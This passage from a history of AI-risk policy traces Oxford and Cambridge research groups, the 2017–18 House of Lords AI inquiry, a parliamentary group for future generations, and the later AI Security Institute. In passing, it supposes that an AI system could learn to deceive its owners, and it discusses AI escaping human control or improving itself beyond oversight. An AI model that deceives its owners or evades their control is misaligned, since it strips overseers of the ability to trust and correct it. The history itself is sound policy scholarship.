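FHI's computer scientists, such as Jan Leike, mostly worked on technical safety. Dafoe is the best example of someone arriving by an academic route, since a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and a game of Go had interested him in AI before he worked with FHI. Flynn is harder to classify. Bostrom recalled that Flynn came with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. The degree does not explain why he was there, because it would have got him a much better job elsewhere.

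The effective altruist community did a lot of the recruiting. GovAI's staff gave six talks at the community's conferences in 2018, and Dafoe recorded his interview at one in London, just after lunch with a table full of people who wanted to join the field. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) mentions a retreat on AI strategy that FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The new research group found thirty volunteers within a year, which few political science departments could have done.

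### The university's name and the community's money

One view of the programme is that officials saw the name of a famous university while effective altruists supplied the people and the money. The Malicious Use report's author list gives this some support. Amanda Askell and Michael Page attended the workshop on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism, but none of the report's 26 authors gave it as an affiliation. Page was one of the 26, but he had moved to OpenAI by then.

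The authors disclosed their ties to funders, however. One of them, Helen Toner, listed the Open Philanthropy Project as her employer, and the acknowledgements mention a grant from FLI. In 2015 Oxford had put Musk's name before its own in the headline of its announcement. The name that officials noticed was not always a university's, and Kelly had credited OpenAI.

The claim about money is accurate only for the later years. Sandberg lists about £4.4 million that FHI received between 2005 and 2016 from the Oxford Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors, more than half of it from the school. The Open Philanthropy Project gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the earlier £4.4 million, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The programme also received money from less committed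 funders, including the Leverhulme Trust, a long-established British research charity.

As part of the university, FHI had to follow its rules when spending the new money. Much of the 2018 grant went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped the hiring altogether.

A sceptic could object that funders who had already made up their minds chose the research questions. FLI and the Open Philanthropy Project believed that advanced AI might be catastrophic before they funded research on it at Oxford, and the joint centre promised in its application to concentrate on the long term. Researchers who concluded that the danger was negligible would have weakened the case for funding their own jobs.

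Sandberg replies that this money made FHI freer. In its early years, he writes, the institute had to produce papers on less relevant subjects to pay the bills, whereas a funder that shared its aims and attached no restrictions let researchers study what they thought mattered most. Dafoe answered part of the objection in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for a machine learning conference, where he argued that studying a risk does not imply that it is probable, only that attention might reduce it.

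Sandberg's reply shows that the funders did not interfere, but they had little reason to, since they had chosen people who already agreed with them. The publications are better evidence of independence. Grace and colleagues reported that most AI researchers thought an intelligence explosion improbable, a finding that must have been unwelcome to some who had funded work on it. Matthijs Maas, who worked with GovAI, co-wrote a paper arguing that slow, "boring" weaknesses in society might be a bigger problem than the dramatic dangers that usually got attention.

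Less committed funders had also influenced the research. Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers were relying too heavily on the same flawed catastrophe models. The question was sensible, but Sandberg says it was never a natural fit for the institute.

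## The House of Lords inquiry and a new parliamentary group, 2017–2018

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a select committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Nick Bostrom was its first witness. That autumn, while the committee heard evidence, students in Cambridge founded a parliamentary group to promote the interests of people not yet born. Bostrom spoke to the group the following summer and gave a very different account of AI from the one he had given the committee.

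### The peers and their witnesses

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the committee. The other 12 members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the science writer Matt Ridley, the film producer David Puttnam and the Bishop of Oxford. Martin Rees, who had helped to found CSER, was a member of the Lords but not of the committee.

The peers received 223 written submissions, more than three times as many as the Commons committee had in 2016, and heard 57 witnesses between October and December. *AI in the UK*, which the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published on 16 April 2018, lists everyone who gave evidence. The three research centres most concerned with AI risk all took part, including the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, CSER's sister organisation in Cambridge.

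| Research centre | Spoken evidence | Written evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | Bostrom, at the first session on 10 October 2017 | Yes |
| CSER | None | Yes |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | None, but peers met its academics in Cambridge on 16 November | Yes |

Bostrom had given evidence to Parliament before. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2015) lists him as a witness before the Digital Skills Committee on 22 July 2014, the month *Superintelligence* came out. The committee probably invited him because of his work at Oxford, since few of its members could have read the book by then.

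### What Bostrom told the peers

Bostrom shared the first session with two computer scientists: Wendy Hall of Southampton, who was co-chairing a review of AI for the government, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Clement-Jones asked them to name the biggest opportunities and risks of the coming decade. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Bostrom began with better search engines, self-driving cars and research on how the brain works, then mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall said that most of his examples were "pretty negative", but none of them involved a machine escaping human control.

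Bostrom's list covered only ten years because of how the question was worded, which partly explains why he left out superintelligence, and he could reasonably do so. He could still have mentioned Katja Grace's survey, in which AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within nine years.

Ridley himself raised general AI, asking Wooldridge about his written statement that there had been essentially no progress towards it. Wooldridge described general AI as the Hollywood dream of conscious machines and said it was "not in sight at the moment", though not impossible. Bostrom's worry did not depend on consciousness, but he did not point this out.

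Giddens doubted that a machine could ever grasp meaning. He cited the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which somebody who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Bostrom replied that older programs might use the letter A to stand for an apple but could not recognise one. A neural network learned from pictures what apples look like, and a robot could connect that knowledge to handling real ones. Bostrom answered Giddens well, but his reply was not about safety.

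Bostrom came closest to his usual subject when the Bishop of Oxford asked about regulation. Like Wooldridge, he saw no need for a general AI law. But he thought it might not be too early to commit to developing AI for the common good, given the "more radical visions" of what would happen if the field really succeeded. He wanted that success to benefit all of humanity, not just one company or country. He did not discuss the possibility that nobody could control the machines.

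Ridley, who had debated with Bostrom in Mexico the year before, then quoted FHI's written evidence, which suggested that the government commit to fostering AI research "for the common good". Ridley compared this to the Warnock inquiry and asked whether Britain could attract researchers by settling the ethics early. In 2016, FHI and its allies had asked MPs for a Warnock-style commission, but Bostrom now answered "Not exactly", because he did not think anyone could work out all the ethics of AI and put them in place. He suggested that Britain occupy the moral high ground instead, which might appeal to researchers who wanted a responsible employer.

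The written evidence addressed the risks more directly. A critic of the peers' report, writing for The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, conceded that Bostrom "didn't go into the risks" in person, but pointed out that FHI's submission explicitly discussed long-term safety and offered to help with policy. In *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Beard (2017) reported that one of the three sections of the CSER researchers' submission dealt with the possibility that future advances in AI would pose a catastrophic risk. Another covered what governments could do about it and how they might make the problem worse.

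### "Far more mundane"

The peers wrote in their summary that they had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but believed the real opportunities and risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They were more concerned about biased data, the power of large technology companies, decisions that nobody could explain, and workers who would need retraining.

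The peers wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, and cited only Wooldridge's written submission. If he meant the same thing in writing as he did in person, they had relied on a claim about consciousness. Their own definition of general AI was broader and included any machine that could convincingly simulate all of a person's intellectual capacities, whether or not it really thought.

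It was also a bad time to judge progress. In June 2017, the month the Lords appointed the committee, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind the general-purpose language models of the following decade. Hardly anyone saw its importance then, so the peers can't be blamed for missing it, but it shows how little they could infer from a lack of visible progress.

Many AI researchers had complained to the committee that Hollywood and the press gave people an unduly negative view of the technology. Some added that talk of superintelligence distracted from more immediate problems. The peers cited two professors for this claim: Toby Walsh, the Australian who had answered Musk in 2017, and John Naughton, who wrote about technology. But a danger can be real even if talk of it distracts from other problems. The committee made 74 recommendations, so it could probably have considered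 superintelligence without neglecting biased data.

In its report's chapter on engaging the public, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recorded a disagreement about who was to blame for the hype around AI. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič accused scientists of exaggerating AI's potential in order to win grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter complained of "utter puff" in the media but thought researchers were responsible for correcting it. Some witnesses wanted the government to build public trust in AI, while others warned that some uses of AI would not deserve trust. The peers cited nobody in the chapter who took superintelligence seriously, although FHI and CSER had both written to them.

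The House of Lords committee's report treated superintelligence mainly as a problem of public opinion. Its chapter on mitigating the risks of AI had sections on legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, but none on loss of control.

As in the White House report, the footnotes nevertheless cited someone from the AI risk community, Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI and now worked for the Open Philanthropy Project. The peers thought he had argued "convincingly" that some histories exaggerated how much early AI researchers had promised. They used his work only in their history of the field, but it was also relevant to their verdict on the field's future. People who doubted that general AI was coming often relied on the long record of failed predictions, and Muehlhauser had found that many early researchers were more cautious than their reputation suggested.

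### The common good and the power to deceive

The peers thought new laws covering all of AI would be inappropriate at that stage, and preferred to leave regulation to the bodies that already supervised each industry. Bostrom had given them much the same advice. The peers also proposed five principles as the basis for a voluntary code, and possibly for later law.

Kelly's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Crucial says House of Lords* quoted two of the principles, one of which was that people should develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity". This is very close to the commitment in FHI's written evidence and to what Bostrom told the Bishop of Oxford, and Ridley had read FHI's wording aloud at the first session. It may be the clearest sign of FHI's influence on the report, but "the common good" is a stock phrase, and a committee that included a bishop could easily have used it without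 FHI's influence.

The other principle was that AI should never have the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive" people. The rest of the inquiry suggests that this referred to weapons and fraud, although out of context it could be a response to Bostrom's book. At the first session, Wooldridge had described a cheap drone that could recognise a human being, fly down and explode, and the peers later discussed autonomous weapons in their chapter on risks. They had also considered fake videos, fraudulent emails and chatbots that customers mistake for people, which would explain the word "deceive".

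The principle would do little to prevent a loss of control, because it forbids people from giving a machine certain powers, while Bostrom was worried about powers that a machine would acquire for itself. A company could obey the principle when it designed a system and still find that the system had learned to deceive its owners.

Two of the recommendations came closer to the AI risk groups' interests. The peers wanted AI research funders to require applicants to show they had considered how others might misuse their work. This resembled a recommendation in the Malicious Use report, which the peers had cited. They also asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where countries, companies and academics would agree on a common framework for developing AI ethically. The summit could have discussed loss of control, although it was not on the proposed agenda.

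### The government's reply and the Lords debate

The government replied in June 2018, and the Lords debated the report on 19 November. Clement-Jones opened the debate by describing the "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" in the media when the committee began its work. He said that the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk" (Parallel Parliament, 2018). He added that its members were not blind optimists either, and that the evidence had persuaded them that the risks could be avoided or reduced.

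Once again, a politician used Musk's name as a convenient label for a view he wanted to reject. Clement-Jones did not mention Bostrom, who held a similar view and had been the committee's first witness.

Clement-Jones called the government's reply a "mixed scorecard". Ministers had accepted the need for an ethical approach to AI and were setting up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had begun studies of bias and the targeting of individuals online. The Department of Health had given only qualified support to transparency. The Ministry of Defence still used a definition of autonomous weapons that no other country shared, which he found "deeply worrying". He did not complain about the long-term risk, since the committee had made no request on it that ministers could refuse. He also did not say what had happened to the London summit.

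The next speaker, Chris Holmes, a Conservative, feared that the public would reject AI as it had rejected genetically modified crops, and presented Warnock's work as the way to avoid this. Clive Hollick, a Labour peer, then spoke about productivity, jobs and the transfer of DeepMind's health business to Google.

### A group for future generations

Any members of Parliament who share an interest can form an all-party parliamentary group. Parliament recognises these groups but gives them no powers or budget. An outside organisation usually acts as the secretariat, booking rooms, inviting speakers and keeping the list of members. Many charities and companies pay for this work because it gives them regular contact with politicians.

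The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations began as a student research project. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan belonged to the Future of Sentience Society, a Cambridge student society that CSER helped create in 2016. They compared how different countries represent the interests of people not yet born. According to CSER, they chose a parliamentary group for Britain because it would have direct access to politicians and stay independent of the government. Their local MP, Daniel Zeichner, became the group's chair in October 2017, and Rees became one of its officers.

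CSER wrote openly that the group would allow it to challenge political short-termism and have more productive discussions about future generations, "and hence existential risk". Simon Beard, who had written CSER's evidence to the Lords, told the first meeting that a technology such as AI was hard to regulate before anyone knew its full potential, but that its development was also easiest to influence then.

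The group held its public launch in Parliament on 22 January 2018. CSER reported that 17 other MPs and peers had joined Zeichner by then. Rees told the audience that the main technological risks were biological, cyber and AI-related. Hanton (2018), in *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, noted that the background of the Cambridge students who founded the group was very much in existential risk. The students wrote in the *Huffington Post* that they would focus on "extreme technological risks". Politicians could still join because of climate change or the national debt, and CSER named environmental change as one of the group's likely subjects.

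The students approached officials much as the Oxford researchers had approached Finnish diplomats, but instead of asking for a meeting, they had created an organisation that could keep inviting officials.

### The meeting on long-term AI risk

The group held its second meeting, which was about AI, with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, of which Clement-Jones was co-chair and the Bishop of Oxford treasurer. The meeting must have taken place in 2018, because one of the speakers, Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, posted her talk in July 2018 and mentioned the Malicious Use report in it. The APPG for Future Generations' account of the evening, *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, dates it to 19 July 2017, but the APPG for Future Generations did not exist until October 2017.

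Rees chaired, and asked the audience to imagine how people in the 22nd century would look back on AI. Ed Felten, who had led the White House inquiry, spoke first. He expected AI to remain narrow and improve steadily, without an intelligence explosion. He thought people might lose control of machines by building systems too complex to understand or secure, but he did not expect machines to seize control. He thought governments could learn from dealing with such problems while they were still small. His officials had made a similar argument in 2016, that the right policies were almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligent AI were justified.

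Bryson (2018) argued that intelligence is a physical process that takes time, space and energy. A machine that can choose among 100 actions at each step has 10,000 possible two-step plans and a million three-step plans, and the number soon exceeds what any computer can search. She concluded that "omniscience is not a real threat." That is true, but people face the same limits, and a machine could outdo them without searching every possibility, as AlphaGo did when it beat Lee Sedol at Go.

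Bostrom spoke next, and this time he did go into the risks. He said there was a very real chance that general AI would emerge within a few decades, and gave policymakers three problems to solve:

- **Control.** If nobody could make very powerful systems do what people intended, he thought it virtually certain that they would eventually harm humanity. Researchers were working on this, but with far too little money.
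- **Coordination.** Countries and companies might race to build AI for an advantage over one another, as they had with earlier weapons.
- **The treatment of AI systems.** People already accept that a laboratory mouse can suffer, but had no criteria for deciding when a machine's interests might matter, and so might commit atrocities without realising it.

Shahar Avin of CSER gave the most practical talk, on what a government could try to regulate. Algorithms, he said, spread too easily to regulate. Governments were already debating data, and they influenced the supply of skilled people through education, though to promote economic growth rather than to reduce risk. Hardware looked more promising, because some countries had much more computing power than others, but officials knew very little about what people were using it for.

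Bryson was annoyed that Bostrom had the slot after hers, and published her objections to what he said. He had cited AlphaGo as a case of explosive progress, but she said that graphs by Felten and Miles Brundage showed steady improvement at Go, and that people could have used them to predict the result to within a few months. She also rejected his claim that researchers had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years, saying that engineers had worked on safety-critical software for decades and that her own doctorate was on a related subject.

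Her most important objection, which she credited to Felten, was that nobody would combine all of AI's separate skills in one system and give it the motives of an ape. Developers of language models later combined many of those skills. Her point about motives was much the same as LeCun's reply to Musk, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on such motives.

### Who chose the question

Bostrom was asked different questions in October 2017 and July 2018, and had not changed his mind in between. The Lords committee asked him about the coming decade. The student-run group held a meeting on long-term risks and asked "How do we make AI safe for humans?", the question he had spent years on. A witness before a select committee cannot choose the question or the speakers, but the people who run a parliamentary group's events can.

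Unlike the group, the committee published its evidence, required its members to listen to people they disagreed with, and made recommendations that the government had to answer. Politicians went to the group's meetings only if they wanted to, and the group's account of the evening names no parliamentarian except Rees. Nobody had to reply to Bostrom or Avin, and no action by a minister can be traced to what they said.

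But the group could keep meeting after the committee had reported and stopped work. Students ran its secretariat at first, so it probably cost very little. Effective altruists and their allies later paid to keep it going. According to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, the group had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022. In February 2020 the group backed a draft Future Generations Bill, which drew on the paper that Jones, O'Brien and Ryan had written as students.

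## What the people and institutions of this period did in government after 2018

In 2015 Sebastian Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt said they hoped to affect policy in 5 to 15 years. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up a state institute to test the most advanced systems. By then, several people who had worked at FHI, CSER and OpenAI in the 2010s were in government or at laboratories that governments consulted, though it is hard to tell whether ministers acted because of these people.

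### Careers after 2018

Jason Matheny, who had helped lead the 2016 federal research plan, rose furthest in Washington. In January 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University with $55 million from the Open Philanthropy Project. In 2021 he joined the Biden White House, where, according to CSET, he held three titles at once, all in technology and national security. He became president of RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a note for a congressional hearing. He still held the post in May 2026, when RAND announced a new head for its national security research. That announcement, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President* (2026), also mentions a center devoted to the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, which the JASON scientists had described to the Pentagon as an overrated subject.

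Jade Leung took the most direct route from the Oxford programme into government. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she helped found and lead the programme at FHI, and was then governance lead at OpenAI. She became chief technology officer of the new British institute, and in August 2025 also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*). She gave up both jobs in September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with "a leading role" in establishing the institute, but does not say whether officials wanted her for her research at Oxford or for her knowledge of how OpenAI worked.

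Others who wrote the Malicious Use report went to laboratories. Jack Clark became OpenAI's policy director and, according to CSET's *Jack Clark*, was also a fellow of Matheny's centre. He and Dario Amodei were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021. Clark now leads the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic has asked to consider, among other questions, who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024. Allan Dafoe went to Google DeepMind, where he is director of frontier safety and governance, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. Helen Toner worked at CSET and joined OpenAI's board, which briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

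Shahar Avin, who had chaired the Malicious Use workshop with Brundage, joined the British institute on secondment. In May 2024 CSER announced that he would lead a government grants programme on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. This work was closer to the subject of the 2018 report than to superintelligence.

Terah Lyons, who had helped to run the White House inquiry, is a useful comparison because she had no evident tie to the AI risk groups. She no longer leads the Partnership on AI and has worked for JPMorgan Chase since January 2024. MIT Technology Review's *Terah Lyons* gives her title as global head of AI policy. AI became so important after 2018 that almost anyone with several years' experience in AI policy was in demand. The success of FHI alumni would be stronger evidence of the institute's influence if people like Lyons had done noticeably worse.

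### The Oxford and Cambridge institutions

The Oxford programme on AI governance left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, still called GovAI. FHI stayed at Oxford, where the faculty it belonged to had stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts and closed FHI on 16 April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit. By then the governance researchers no longer needed Oxford's name. In 2025 GovAI was studying how outsiders might check whether AI companies kept their own safety commitments.

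CSER survived at Cambridge and continued to report successes. In its 2021 statement, the University of Cambridge claimed that CSER had a "significant influence" on a European Commission white paper on AI. As evidence, it offered a copy of the advice CSER had sent, which shows that CSER had access to the Commission but not that it influenced the white paper.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, took over some of the work of talking to officials. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the study of existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn that the think tank had been channelling advice from the field's prominent scholars into the British government. Its supporters would repeat this with pride. Both sides have a reason to think the advice mattered, so their agreement is weaker evidence that it did than it looks.

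### The Lords inquiry into extreme risks

In October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a committee to examine how the government assessed and planned for risks. Martin Rees of CSER was a member. Toby Ord of FHI, who had co-written a chapter for the government's chief scientific adviser in 2014, sent the committee a plan that included salaries, grades and office costs.

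In *Three lines of defence*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, including one in ten from unaligned AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. He called these rough personal estimates and said other experts would differ. He wanted a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, an independent institute to audit the government's work, and eight small units inside departments. The whole plan would cost £8.26 million a year. He said philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies.

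One of the eight units would deal with AI. It would have three civil servants and cost £260,000 a year. Its possible projects included tracking progress in AI, bringing technical experts into government and giving safety researchers free computing power. Ord thought AI was three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe, but gave the biological unit six staff and about twice the money. He had good tactical reasons for this in the middle of a pandemic, and it also followed the old Oxford approach of presenting AI as one danger among several.

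In CSER's *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues told the peers that there was a "window of opportunity" to set international norms for AI. They recommended that Britain lead on arms control for military AI, especially where it might affect nuclear weapons. In December 2021 the committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer. The proposal resembled the central part of Ord's plan, but Covid alone had given the peers an obvious reason to want such an office.

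In September 2021 Prime Minister Boris Johnson cited Ord in a speech to the United Nations about climate change. The same month the government published a National AI Strategy, in which it promised to take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The strategy was mostly about investment and skills, and the promise came with no new unit or budget. ChatGPT was released 14 months later, so it cannot have prompted the promise.

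### The summit and the institute

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks millions of people had used a system that could write essays and computer code. British policy then changed quickly. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind such systems, mainly to build the country's own ability to make and use them. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei, who by then ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the official account, they discussed risks up to and including "existential threats". Six days later, the three men signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

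In June Sunak announced the summit and appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written about the danger of "God-like AI", to lead the taskforce, whose main job was now safety. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

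Its leaders and founders came from several places.

| Person | Role | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | One of the founders | Policy adviser in the technology department from about 2022 |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, now vice-chair | GovAI at FHI, then OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Technical safety research | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
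| Henry de Zoete | Director from 2026 | Government adviser and start-up founder |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer from 2026 | Civil servant on the Covid-19 and Ukraine taskforces |

Only Leung came from one of the institutions that had written to officials in 2016. Rajkumar had advised the government for two years by August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), so he probably arrived a few months before ChatGPT. Burnikell needed no outside network to be chosen, since he had worked on some of the government's most urgent programmes before becoming head of safety in the original taskforce, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. De Zoete's company had gone through Y Combinator, Altman's old firm, but he had also been a government adviser for years (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

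The taskforce's first advisory board was also mixed. It included Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", as well as the head of GCHQ, a senior doctor, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, who had become publicly worried about AI risk only that year.

### Did the early work pay off?

One reading of these events is that the groups of the 2010s had prepared people and ideas for a moment they could not predict. When ministers suddenly wanted to know whether AI might escape control, few civil servants had studied the question, but Leung and Christiano had spent years on it. Papers published before the institute opened had developed the idea of testing models for dangerous abilities, and Leung and Dafoe had co-written one of them. Their vocabulary also reached government. In July 2023 Leung and others from GovAI and the laboratories published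 a paper on regulating what they termed "frontier AI", and in September the government renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

On the other reading, officials had been told about the danger for nine years and had done very little until ChatGPT made it visible. Then the heads of three large companies said that their own products might be catastrophic, and a prime minister could hardly ignore them. The change in the taskforce's purpose supports this reading. In April ministers mostly wanted British models, but by June, after the meeting in Downing Street, they mostly wanted safe ones. The laboratories could still have supplied staff such as Irving even if FHI had never existed. In an explanation published by the AI Security Institute, Irving said he had moved because he feared that progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, which he could have learned at work.

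The second reading has a weakness, because the company heads had not formed their views in isolation. Altman had recommended Bostrom's book in 2015, and Amodei had co-written the Malicious Use report. Even if the company heads were the ones who got governments' attention in 2023, some of what they said came from the earlier debate. Hassabis is a partial exception, since he was warning Elon Musk about AI two years before Bostrom's book came out.

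The 2021 strategy is the best evidence against saying that ChatGPT explains everything, and the lack of any action on it is the best evidence against saying that the groundwork was enough. It seems most likely that ChatGPT and the companies determined when the government acted, while the earlier work affected whom it hired and what it asked them to do. Several kinds of evidence could test this:

- **Papers from Downing Street in spring 2023.** If civil servants had already drafted plans for a safety institute before Sunak met the company heads, and had drawn on GovAI or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the first reading would gain a lot. If the plans began with a request from the companies, it would lose as much.
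- **Hiring records.** These would show whether the taskforce recruited people through personal contacts from FHI and effective altruism, or advertised and got its best applicants from the laboratories.
- **Other countries.** ChatGPT reached France and Germany as well, but Britain held the first summit. That points towards something particular to Britain. Unfortunately for the comparison, Britain had both the Oxford and Cambridge groups and DeepMind's head office.

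### The critics' case

If the early networks mattered, it is fair to ask who chose them. Carla Zoe Cremer had worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER, and their objection begins with the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition included any permanent failure to reach humanity's potential, including its technological potential. As Cremer and Kemp point out, this puts a billion years in which people lived fairly and sustainably, but without much new technology, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which most people would find bizarre.

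Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to three beliefs: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and that the far future usually matters most. All three are minority views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broad family of theories that includes the second belief. Counting future lives also produces enormous numbers. Cremer and Kemp quote Matheny's own low estimate of about 10 million billion people, which assumes humanity never leaves the Earth. Someone who accepts such a number could use it to justify nearly any emergency measure today. They therefore warn that the field might recommend measures that do more harm than the risks themselves, and argue that a small group backed by billionaires should not decide for everyone which risks are worth taking.

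One reply is that people can object to being killed by a machine without holding these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that many moral theories give reasons to care about extinction. Official texts have also relied on ordinary ideas of harm, and the Bletchley declaration does not mention humanity's cosmic potential. In its evidence to the Lords, CSER partly addressed the critics' concerns by asking for policies that could win support "from across society". But it also quoted Bostrom's disputed definition word for word, so the definition did reach Parliament, even if no minister acted on it.

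Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published a different criticism in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group whose members share both moral convictions and ways of deciding what is true. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, and argued that these reinforced one another. In the strongest version of this case, a student reads on a forum that AI may end the world, gets career advice from a charity that agrees, wins a prize that the same donors fund, and then appears before a politician as an independent expert. Disagreeing at any stage would make the student less likely to reach the next. When Cremer and Kemp released an early version of their paper in 2021, they wrote that some colleagues had discouraged them from publishing it, partly for fear of upsetting donors.

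New fields usually begin with a few people who know one another, so the description alone does not show that the community was wrong. A better test is whether outsiders reach the same conclusions. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent modern neural networks without needing these donors, came to share the worry in 2023. Many equally distinguished researchers, such as Yann LeCun, did not. Anyone can now test a model for deception or dangerous skills and publish the result, which was impossible in 2016. Ahmed's criticism applies more strongly to forecasts and estimates such as Ord's one in ten, because no experiment can check them.

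The third complaint was about money and access. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had funded, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had also given $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from bias and surveillance to distant catastrophes and to licensing rules that small companies could not afford.

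Scientific societies had already been sending fellows to Congress for fifty years, and members had few technical staff of their own. Congressional offices choose and supervise their fellows, and Congress did not pass the licensing law that critics feared. These are good answers to the charge that donors controlled policy, but they don't show whether the fellows changed which questions members asked. Settling that would require comparing the offices that took fellows with similar offices that did not.

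The evidence of influence is stronger for RAND. In December 2023, *Politico* reported that RAND staff had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models, an idea close to what Altman had proposed in 2015. RAND routinely advises officials, and the White House was free to ignore its advice. Still, this is about the closest the record comes to linking the community's donors to a binding rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

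In September 2023, *Politico* argued that people connected to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans. This is only partly right, because many of the institute's leaders came from the civil service, GCHQ and business. On the eve of the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaigners and academics told Sunak that the people most affected by AI had been left out. The guest list did favour companies and governments.

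### From "little impact" to a "tipping point"

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a point where it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, set out his principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". White House officials had also described AI improving itself in 2016, but drew a very different conclusion.

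| | October 2016 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How close is it? | General AI "very unlikely" within 20 years (White House) | Self-improving AI may be approaching (Burnham) |
| How much should it matter? | "Little impact on current policy" (White House) | Top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies |
| Who keeps watch? | A White House subcommittee, relying on what companies chose to tell it | A British institute with its own researchers, relying on companies to cooperate |
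| What should governments agree? | A strategy for international talks (White House); a commission on AI (MPs) | A "Manchester Compact" on AI safety |

Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute that de Zoete and Burnikell had signed. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he told the committee that the institute was not certain but believed AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) added that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. The government's own staff were now giving a warning about testing similar to the one Bostrom had given as a philosopher in 2014.

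The institute is also far larger than the AI unit that Ord proposed in 2021. ABC News reported that its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. That puts the British budget at about $80 million, more than 200 times the cost of Ord's proposed unit.

Some of what Burnham wants from other countries would have been familiar to the letter-writers of 2016. He called for AI that people can correct when it goes wrong, which Bostrom had called interruptibility. He also called for independent checks on developers and quick reports of incidents, which are close to Altman's old plan. The compact has not yet been negotiated, and a summit is planned for November 2027. Burnham asked companies to be transparent but did not announce a law requiring it. The only bill he promised was on cyber security, after an attack on the welfare department that he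 said had involved AI.

Other governments had not moved with him either. Obama had at least wanted officials to watch for general AI, but Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

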